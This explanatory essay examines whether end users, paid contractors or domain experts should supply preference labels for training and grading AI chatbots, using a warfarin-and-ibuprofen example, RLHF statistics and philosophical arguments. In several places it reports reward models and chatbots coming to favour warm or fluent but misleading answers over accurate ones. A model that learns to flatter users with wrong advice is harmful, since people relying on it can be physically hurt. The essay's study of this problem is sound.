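# Who should judge AI outputs: users, contractors or experts as the source of preference labels

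## How preference labels are collected, and from whom

Developers of AI chatbots train and grade their models using people's judgements of responses. A preference label records one such judgement, either that a person (the rater) preferred one response to another or the score they gave a single response. The rater may be an end user, a contractor or a domain expert. End users wrote the prompt and wanted the answer. Developers pay contractors to judge responses, usually to other people's prompts and by written instructions. Domain experts have professional training in the subject, such as a physician judging medical advice. These groups often disagree about the same pair of responses, so the choice of rater can change both what a model learns and how good it appears to be.

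Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A opens with sympathy, then wrongly tells her that ibuprofen is fine as long as she takes it with food. Answer B is short and flat but correct. It tells her not to take ibuprofen because combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and adds that paracetamol is the usual choice but she should check with her pharmacist first.

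The woman may well pick A, because it is friendly, gives her the yes she was hoping for, and looks fine to somebody who has never heard of the interaction. If she takes a few tablets and nothing happens, she will go on thinking A was the good answer. Economists call this a credence quality, meaning one that the recipient cannot check even after using the product. A contractor who doesn't know her reads the same pair, and his label depends on whether he looks the drugs up and on what his instructions tell him to put first. A pharmacist picks B in seconds and may object that it leaves something out, but can't tell whether this particular woman would trust so curt an answer. All three labels are sincere, and the dataset records each of them in the same way, as one response preferred to another.

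### From a prompt to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank responses. The developer then pools the rankings when several people judged the same item. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the pooled judgement. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

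Someone has to write the prompts before anyone can judge the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels. About 27,000 of the 33,000 prompts used to train its reward model came from customers, and contractors wrote the rest. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write the prompts and judge the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors enter any prompt they like and vote on answers from two unnamed models.

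Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. OpenAI sped this up by having contractors rank between four and nine responses at once, since a single ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairs over scores for individual responses because they saw no easy way to hold a large, mixed crowd to one grading standard. However, a bare choice doesn't show how much better the rater thought the winner was. Anthropic's interface did let raters mark the strength of a preference, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, whether moderate or strong.

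Pooling turns thousands of such choices into one number per model. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which assigns each AI model *m* a strength ξ and takes the chance that *m* beats a rival *m′* to be

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

Only the gap between the two strengths matters. If *m* wins 70% of its comparisons with *m′*, the odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33, and the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds), or 0.85. Public leaderboards rescale these strengths to resemble chess Elo ratings, a step that Arena describes as purely cosmetic. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, and a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points.

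The method assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If *m* beats *m′* 70% of the time, and *m′* beats a third model 70% of the time, the two gaps add up to 1.69, so *m* should beat the third model about 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. The formula also doesn't account for who voted. A 70% win rate gives a gap of 0.85 whether everyone leans mildly towards *m*, or seven people in ten always prefer it and the other three, perhaps the pharmacists, never do.

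Developers put the pooled result to two uses. The first is grading: the strengths become a league table, or a test of whether this month's version beats last month's. The second is training, and here the labels have to stretch a long way. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran through 256,000 responses, far too many to show to people one by one, so the reward model stood in for the raters. It gives any response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and for each pair in the data, with *y*<sub>w</sub> the response the rater chose and *y*<sub>l</sub> the one the rater rejected, it incurs a loss of

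$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A score gap of 0.85 again amounts to a prediction of 70%. If the rater did choose the higher-scoring response, the loss is 0.36; if the rater chose the other one, it is 1.20. Training nudges the scores until the average loss is as small as possible.

A reward model therefore learns whatever its raters reward. If they reliably prefer answers like the warm one about ibuprofen, training favors a reward model that scores warmth above pharmacological accuracy. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot the same way, even on questions that no rater saw. Bai and colleagues found something similar. In the three cases on a separate test set where their reward model was most confidently wrong, it preferred a thorough, well-written but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.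 They also suspected another cause, at least in the worst case, because researchers had written the misleading answer by hand and it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

### What agreement between raters measures

Developers often have no answer key for open-ended prompts, so they check raters against one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That sounds comfortable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

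$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. With two options that each rater picks equally often, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.50, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.50, or 0.46, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Ouyang and colleagues point out that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries also agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so careless contractors are not the obvious explanation. Narrower questions seem to raise agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a response broke one stated rule and agreed on 88.9% of items, for a kappa of 0.76.

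Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly every item deserves the same label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the authors' own labels matched those of an AI judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, on 102 of 105 responses. Kappa was still zero, because the AI judge had labelled every response "faithful", including the three that were not, so its agreement was no better than chance. On data this lopsided, raters can therefore have a low kappa even if they rarely disagree, and they can agree on 97% of items even if one of them misses every rare case.

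For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. If the variance between responses is 2 and the variance between raters scoring the same response is 1, the ICC is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67.

None of these figures measures accuracy, since two raters who are both misled by the warm answer about ibuprofen agree perfectly. Partly for this reason, developers commonly compare each contractor's labels with experts' labels and keep only the contractors who match well. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists this check as standard practice. The developer treats the experts' labels, called gold labels, as correct, though the "expert" may be one of the developer's own researchers.

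### What each group knows, does and gets paid for

The end user is the only person in the process who knows what she meant by the question, what she had already tried, and whether the answer helped. Developers ask very little of her. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Arena users vote by pressing one of four buttons, for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and see the models' names only after voting. They are not paid, but they can use the models for free. Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Some of them presumably type prompts to test the models rather than because they need the answers, which makes them only partly end users.

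Contractors have instructions but must guess what the user intended, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that those guesses may be wrong. Their contractors also could not see where a response would be used. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or made things up, and then ranked the responses, which is more work than casting a vote. Bai and colleagues paid contractors by the hour on Upwork, a freelancing site, and found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations there. But workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked, so a contractor who recognizes that the ibuprofen question is beyond his expertise should leave it unlabeled.

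Domain experts judge whether the content is right, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Developers are paying for scarce time, which makes the exercise hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade AI responses to the kind of decisions European executives face, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the organisers lose access to the people who did the first round.

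The word "expert" can mislead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counted its 58 human judges as "expert-level" because most were graduate students and so more skilled than the average crowd worker. That may be fair for general questions, but a history graduate student judging answers about warfarin is a lay rater, meaning someone who has no training in the subject and didn't ask the question. The groups also overlap. A physician whom a developer pays by the hour is both an expert and a contractor, and Anthropic's crowdworkers, who wrote their own prompts for money, fell between contractors and users.

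### Two ways of choosing contractors in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers measured how often each candidate's labels matched their own, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The researchers also scored the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot offensive speech. After hiring, the researchers answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They conclude that the model was aligned to the contractors' preferences and, through the instructions, to those of the researchers.

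Those instructions changed during the project. Contractors producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when a response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. That exception did not apply in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. A contractor who half-suspected that answer A was wrong could therefore have labelled the ibuprofen pair differently in the two phases, even if his opinion of the answers stayed the same.

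It is unclear what the screening achieved. OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors without testing them. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group, and they agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. However, the choice between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was easy, and the test was meant to measure sensitivity to harmful text, which that comparison would hardly reveal.

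Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let their crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing rather than selecting them based on agreement, because they suspected that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of responses. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of tight checking. Early on, though, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. They had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

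Still, the largest reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, apparently because pooling the labels averaged out some of the noise from individual workers. Pooling can't remove an error that most raters share, and a preference for confident-looking links may be one.

Both pipelines have since been replaced, and less is publicly known about their replacements. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no comparable account of how OpenAI chose its raters for GPT-4 or later work.

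AI judges have since taken over part of the job, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists model comparison, reward modelling and filtering training data among their uses. They still need human labels to check against. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overrate any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrate any model above it. Correcting the score requires a set of responses that people have also labelled.

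## Philosophical arguments about whose judgement should count

Whether the woman, the contractor or the pharmacist should label the two ibuprofen answers depends partly on what the label is for. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, which he calls extension, raters label responses as the system's designers would if they had the time. In the second, raters provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the third, raters have authority, because they stand in for the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

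The rater's role determines how designers should respond when they think a label is wrong. If the rater's job was to extend their judgement, the designers can simply overrule the label, because it was a guess at what they would have chosen. If the rater was giving evidence, it would be irrational to ignore the label, though the designers may have stronger evidence against it. If the rater has authority, the designers have a reason to act on the label even if they still believe it is mistaken, just as a candidate who loses an election has a reason to concede while still believing she would govern better.

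### What each role requires

Extension is the easiest role to organise. The developer hires people who are likely to label as the designers would and drops those who keep diverging. The instructions can make this explicit, as in Coyne's example, "Which best fits company policy?" Gold labels from the designers are the right check because the raters' job is to match the designers. Disagreement among raters is noise around a single target, and a majority vote can discard it. Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly as extension, and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence gathering.

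Raters who give evidence about a fact need to know something about it, so the developer should favour people with relevant training or experience and may exclude everyone else. The instructions should ask raters to draw on what they know. Agreement is worth measuring here because people who investigate the same fact independently should tend to converge on it. The designers' own gold labels are a poor check unless the designers know pharmacology, and a current drug reference would be better. A majority vote is again defensible, this time because Condorcet's theorem shows that a majority of independent, mostly reliable voters is usually right.

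Raters don't need credentials to provide evidence about a community's opinions. A developer who wants to know whether a song lyric offends people can look for raters who are unusually good at judging public opinion, or can poll a representative sample. Coyne suggests asking "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", but that wording suits the first group better than the second. Suppose 35% of the public finds the lyric offensive. If the people in a representative sample report their own reactions, about 35% will say it is offensive. If the developer instead asks them what most people think, and they guess well, nearly all of them will say no, and the labels won't show the 35%. Coyne wants developers to keep the percentage because it is what they set out to learn. For the same reason, he warns them not to treat disagreement between raters, or departures from the designers'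 gold labels, as a sign of bad work.

If raters are to hold authority, the developer should pick them at random or make the group mirror the population, since nothing else gives these particular people a claim to decide. They should know what their answers will affect, so Coyne would ask them directly whether the system should be able to produce a given output. Low agreement among them is no more a fault than a split vote in a parliament. The developer can instead check the procedure, for instance whether the sample was representative and whether people understood the question. Coyne takes majority rule as the natural starting point for pooling answers, but thinks the choice needs further moral argument. People accept losing a vote partly because they expect to win others, but if thousands of questions split the same way, a reward model that learns only the majority's answer will go against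 the same minority every time.

Coyne thinks a lone rater of chatbot responses has no authority, but a representative group could have some if the designers consent to abide by its verdicts, as when a government sets up an independent agency and then does not interfere with it. He concedes that developers seldom give such consent explicitly. They could also withdraw it easily, since a company can stop using a panel's labels.

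### Mixed roles and separate pipelines

Many projects ask raters to fill several roles at once. Coyne considers authority and extension inconsistent. A panel can't speak independently for the public if the developer picked its members for agreeing with the designers, coached them with worked examples, and overrules them when they disagree. Extension and evidence usually conflict too. A contractor who believes a response is dangerous, but knows that company policy treats it as harmless, has to choose between reporting his belief and applying the policy, and the dataset won't show which he did. The two roles are compatible when the designers themselves want to track the facts. "Label this as we would" then amounts to "find out whether it's true", and the developer should hire people who can do that.

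Evidence and authority combine more easily, because a verdict can deserve respect both for being probably right and for who reached it. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the political philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. But a rater who has to seek the truth and represent her community may be unable to do both.

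Confusion about raters' roles can cause practical problems. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or the community's standards. If different contractors did different things, the pooled labels mixed judgements made by different standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, though he has no data to show it. He is more troubled by developers who claim that their raters are independent when they aren't. In what he calls "responsibility laundering", a company says that experts or the public decided while keeping control itself, so it appears to have handed over responsibility for any harm when it has kept most of it.

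He proposes that developers split quality into separate dimensions and build a pipeline for each, with its own raters, instructions and pooling rule, instead of asking one group for one overall verdict. Even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the ibuprofen pair, pharmacists might score accuracy while people like the woman score warmth.

Someone then has to put the scores back together, because training still needs to favour one answer. Suppose the friendly answer A scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, while the correct answer B scores 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth. If accuracy gets a weight of *w* and warmth gets the rest, B comes out ahead when

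$$w + 0.3(1 - w) > 1 - w$$

which means when *w* is above about 0.41. A developer who sets *w* at 0.35 will train its chatbot towards the dangerous answer, even with flawless labels from both groups. Coyne acknowledges the problem. He replies that a single overall label already contains some such weighting, only out of sight, and that developers can ask of the weights, too, whether to settle them by extension, evidence or authority. That's fair, but it leaves the most consequential choice unassigned. A developer could also rule that no amount of warmth makes up for a dangerous error, and somebody would have to have the standing to make that rule.

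### Coyne's four examples

Coyne chooses a role mainly by the kind of standard a response has to meet. He wants evidence about the facts when the standard holds whatever anyone believes, and evidence about a community when the standard consists of what that community believes or values. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, he allows either extension or authority. The company's property rights and the wish to have someone clearly accountable for harm are then reasons for extension, while democratic legitimacy is a reason for authority. The scheme works better on some of his four examples than on others.

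Coyne assigns medication dosage, the easy case, to evidence about facts because designers are no better than raters at judging it. But the average contractor is no better at it than the designers, so the conclusion holds only if the raters are pharmacists, physicians or others who know about doses. Answering a question about a dose also involves deciding how strongly to warn the user and when to send her to a doctor. Those decisions depend partly on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be settled entirely by consulting a drug reference.

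Coyne would let the designers decide whether their chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because there is no correct answer and the product is theirs. He allows that raters may know more about customers' tastes than the designers do. That exception probably covers most cases, since companies generally want customers to like the tone, and the right raters to hire are then those who know what customers like. Tone can also affect whether people follow advice. If B's curtness puts the woman off, she may ignore its answer and take the ibuprofen.

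His example of offensiveness is whether a chatbot should reproduce offensive words from popular music. He would survey the community to find out what it thinks. But if 35% of people object, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to withhold the words, and whose reactions to count, since the music's fans and the general public may differ a good deal.

The political example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne treats this as a question of authority. He accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but thinks that refusing to state it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel may have some claim to decide whether the chatbot should discuss the election, but it has no claim to decide who won. Joe Biden won, and a panel that voted otherwise would be wrong. A developer who asks the panel which of two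 responses it prefers will collect both decisions in a single label.

### The case for experts

The most practical reason to prefer experts is that users often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, even afterwards. Economists classify goods by how buyers learn about them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they have to inspect, and wine, which they have to drink. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods to this classification, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. For example, a patient whose surgeon took out a healthy appendix may feel much the same as one whose appendix was diseased.

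A chatbot's answers can have all these kinds of qualities. The woman can judge their tone as she reads, and she can test a recipe by cooking it, but the safety of the ibuprofen is a credence quality. If she votes right after reading, her vote is good evidence about tone, weak evidence about recipes and almost none about drug interactions.

Economists who study credence goods worry mostly about experts. The mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that long after customers have paid, they still wonder whether they needed the work or even got it. A pharmacist who labels chatbot answers has nothing to sell the user, but she does sell labels to the developer, and a developer who can't judge drug advice will have trouble judging labels on it.

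In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume argued that some opinions about the merits of poems and plays are better than others, even though facts alone don't settle the matter. He thought that ranking the minor poet Ogilby with Milton was as plainly wrong as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. A true judge, in his view, has good sense, fine perception, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of such judges.

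Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both think it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Both men were right even though their reports differed, and a developer who measured only their agreement would have missed this. The key served as a gold label. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, only harder to prove. Experts who judge open-ended answers often have the same difficulty proving that their judgement is good.

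His advice on judging also applies well to rating work. A judge should read a piece more than once, because florid writing can please at first but soon grow tiresome. A critic of a speech must take the position of its intended audience and ask how well the speech serves its purpose. By that standard, even an expert pharmacist judges badly if she marks an answer down for omitting details that a worried patient couldn't use.

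Hume's case for experts does not extend to blameless differences of taste. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One person likes conciseness and another likes a rich, copious style, and Hume sees no standard that could decide between them. Preferences about the length and formality of a chatbot's answers seem much like this, so on these matters a true judge's preference should count the same as anyone else's.

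Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that only people who have experienced two pleasures are competent to judge between them. The better pleasure is the one that all or nearly all of these people prefer, and if they differ, the majority decides. Mill discounts the opinion of a fool who would rather be a fool than Socrates, because the fool knows only his own side of the question. Applied to a pairwise comparison, this means that the rater must be able to appreciate what each response has to offer. A user who appreciates the sympathy in one response but not the importance of a warning in the other fails this test. Professionals don't always do better than users, however. A patient who has struggled through both technical and plain explanations may be a better judge of which are worth having than a specialist who has only ever needed technical ones.

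Mill asks his judges only which pleasure is more worth having, leaving consequences aside, so his argument can't settle a question of drug safety. When people who have known the higher pleasures take to the lower ones, he suspects that they have lost the capacity for the higher. He could answer almost any counterexample this way. A developer does much the same if it drops every expert whose labels don't match the gold labels and then reports that its experts agree with those labels.

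### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone who knows nothing about a subject can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. A developer hiring physicians to label medical answers often has this problem. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and ratings, interests that might bias them, and their track records.

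The experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because he can't check most of the premises. He can notice when one expert keeps rebutting the other's points without being rebutted, which Goldman counts as a modest sign of greater expertise. That is a reason to ask expert raters for written explanations and to let them respond to each other. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since a well-coached witness has both. Credentials rest on the opinions of other experts, so they are only as reliable as the field behind them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argues that the mental health professions have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

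Counting heads is the most tempting method, and Goldman uses probability theory to show how it fails. Let *H* be the claim that answer B is correct, and let *X* and *Y* stand for a first and a second pharmacist endorsing it. Together the two endorsements multiply the odds of *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose the first pharmacist endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The first fraction is then 4, and a novice who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. If the second pharmacist is equally good and reached her view independently, the second fraction is also 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if she endorses whatever her colleague endorses, the second fraction is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. Her endorsement also adds nothing if she goes along with her colleague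 only 40% of the time, but is as likely to do so when he is wrong as when he is right.

High agreement among expert raters is therefore less reassuring if they all trained in the same place or learned the same outdated guideline. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but disputes Goldman's general principle and the assumptions behind his proof. Even a follower's opinion might be informative, because a physician who chooses carefully which colleague to follow gives the novice some evidence that the colleague is worth following.

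Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Developers usually pay the experts who grade their models, so a similar bias is plausible. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to spot, because a second opinion from within the profession will share it. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A pharmacologist grading model outputs, for example, can presumably still be swayed by fluent prose.

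Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of which expert to trust. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. In Goldman's example, only a specialist could say in 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. A developer can likewise include cases whose outcomes it already knows, such as a suspected cancer that a biopsy later confirmed, and see which physicians get them right.

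In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't by itself entitle someone to be in charge, and he calls the mistake of assuming it does the expert/boss fallacy. This objection has little force against having pharmacists check drug interactions, because there they only supply evidence. It matters more when an expert's labels determine how a chatbot handles, for example, questions about assisted dying. A physician knows what different drugs do and how patients tend to fare, but that knowledge doesn't entitle her to settle what millions of adults may discuss with a chatbot, and people can reasonably deny that anyone is an expert on that.

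### The case for users

Consumer sovereignty is the economic principle that consumers' choices should determine what gets made, whatever producers or officials think of their taste. The principle is appealing for chatbots because the user wanted the answer and will live with the result. The user may also have reasons that no other rater can see, such as wanting two lines rather than ten because they are standing in a shop. Although Mill set strict requirements for competent judges in *Utilitarianism*, he argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

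However, consumer sovereignty works best when buyers can learn from a bad purchase, and with credence qualities they often can't. Labelling also differs from buying a lamp for one's own living room, because a user who votes for the warmer answer helps to train a model that other people will use. The principle gives her a strong claim to choose her own chatbot, or to set its tone for herself, but a weaker claim to set it for strangers. It gives her no claim to settle how a response affects third parties, since a user who asked for a convincing fake review may be delighted with one that misleads other people.

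Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make a narrower argument for users: when people have to agree with a system's decisions, as with a filter for toxic comments or a summary of a meeting's main points, developers should train and test it on labels that represent those people. How much this matters depends on the task. A rater who disagrees about how often a name appears in a document has miscounted, but raters asked to recognise sexist or political language have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is part of what the developer needs to know.

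Detailed rules can suppress that disagreement, but the resulting labels can differ from most people's judgement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television shows by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. They succeeded, but the classification put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman, which few viewers would have done.

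Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how hard it is to find out what users want. They had to choose between two filters meant to stop a workplace chatbot from answering inappropriate questions. Out of 7,795 test questions, the stricter filter flagged 988 that the other let through. They asked 80 paid participants about 50 of these questions. The participants were recruited through Prolific and chosen to resemble the chatbot's users in age, education, language and country. They agreed with each other only weakly, but on the whole they judged that the questions called for an opinion or a value judgement. Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter filter would suit users better.

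The labels don't fully support that conclusion. The participants resembled the users on paper but were lay raters, paid $4 to judge questions other people had asked. More importantly, nobody asked them whether the chatbot should refuse to answer. An employee can think the merits of a four-day week are a matter of opinion, for example, and still want the chatbot to explain the arguments.

### The case for a representative public

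A chatbot's answers also affect people who never use it, and users and experts may differ greatly from the general population. The democratic argument is that the public should have a say in how a system behaves when its behaviour has a large effect on public life. Otherwise, Coyne argues, an arbitrary few designers or developers hold the power. He draws on philosophers who favour choosing legislators by lottery instead of election to suggest that a random group of raters could have some authority over the rest of us. He admits that most people would balk at giving that authority to a single randomly chosen person.

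Developers can involve the public at different points. Coyne describes jury learning, a method that Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models each rater in a dataset separately and lets the developer choose which groups should decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions. This makes the choice of judges explicit but leaves it to the developer. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group writes general principles and a language model applies them to individual responses. The public thus sets the principles, which it has the best claim to do, and developers don't need to convene a panel for each response.

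Standpoint epistemology gives a different reason for a broad pool of raters. It holds that people's social position affects what they can know, so those at risk of a harm may be the only ones who can foresee it. Goldman notes a related worry among feminist philosophers, that a field may miss relevant evidence or its significance if it excludes some points of view. This argument is about evidence more than fairness, and it calls for a panel that does not simply mirror the population. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 20 has about a one in three chance of including any of its members. If one member is included and spots a harm that the others miss, she is outvoted 19 to 1. A developer who is looking for harms should recruit more people from such groups than their share of the population, and should investigate the harms they report before averaging their ratings with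 everyone else's.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for broad public participation in decisions about AI. He argues that most of these decisions don't need such participation to be legitimate, that it duplicates the work of existing institutions, and that it uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He adds that the public can also overlook moral problems. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions.

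These objections to public panels are strongest for everyday matters such as tone, where nobody is governing anyone and people who dislike one chatbot can try another. They are weaker for political questions if a few companies come to answer those questions for much of the electorate. Even then, a legislature has a clearer mandate than a few hundred people recruited by a company. It is also unclear which public a panel should represent. A panel that mirrors the population of the United States has no obvious standing to decide what a chatbot tells users in Kenya.

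### What users would prefer if they knew more

Experts and public panels can both overrule the woman who asked the question, and if they do it for her own good, she may call it paternalism. How serious the charge is depends on what they overrule. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, Mill would warn him and let him choose. The woman wants relief from her back pain and presumably doesn't want to bleed internally. A pharmacist who prefers B is correcting a belief, and B only gives a warning.

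A runner who knows that a marathon could worsen his injured foot might still ask for a race plan. A physiotherapist who labels a refusal as the better response is substituting her priorities for his, and she may know no more about his reasons for running than the average contractor does.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is that the right standard is what users would prefer if they were properly informed. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a well-known version in "Moral Realism" (1986). He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton argues that a Lonnie who had full information and reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

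The exact wording of this standard matters for chatbots. A woman who knew everything about warfarin would have no use for either answer. If asked what her uninformed self should read, she would choose B, perhaps with a kinder opening. Experts then supply the facts and the user supplies the aims, so neither decides everything. A developer can partly meet this standard by telling users about the drug interaction and asking them to choose again. Mill's requirement that judges know both pleasures is an early test of the same kind.

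But nobody can observe a fully informed preference. If the physiotherapist guesses what the runner would want if he were fully informed, she may assume he would want what she wants for him, which again puts her judgement in place of his. If she explains the risks to him first, her tone and emphasis may sway him as much as the facts do. Even well-informed people can choose badly. Mill concedes that people often choose a nearer good that they know is less valuable, and a lonely user may pick a flattering answer that he knows does him no good.

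Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that preferences are the wrong target. Preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and some values may not fit on a common scale, in which case any weighting of warmth against accuracy would be arbitrary. The paper proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. This fits cases like that of a pharmacist, who ought to warn a customer about warfarin even if the customer would rather not hear it. Under the proposal, raters could judge responses by the role's standards rather than by what they or the users like. A developer who convened the negotiation would still have to tell the pharmacists, patients and members of the public whether they were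 there to advise or to decide.

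## Mathematical models of many ordinary raters against a few experts

If a pharmacist and a crowd of lay raters are both there to supply evidence about a fact, one can calculate how many of the crowd it takes to match the pharmacist. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so that learning that one voter got it wrong tells you nothing about the others. For an odd number *n* of voters, the majority is then right with probability

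$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises as *n* grows and approaches certainty.

Suppose ordinary raters each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time. If three of them vote, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Eleven raters reach 75% and seventeen reach 80%, which matches one expert who is right 80% of the time. The returns diminish quickly, since going from one rater to three adds five points, and so does going from eleven to seventeen. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote, which would take 39 ordinary raters to match.

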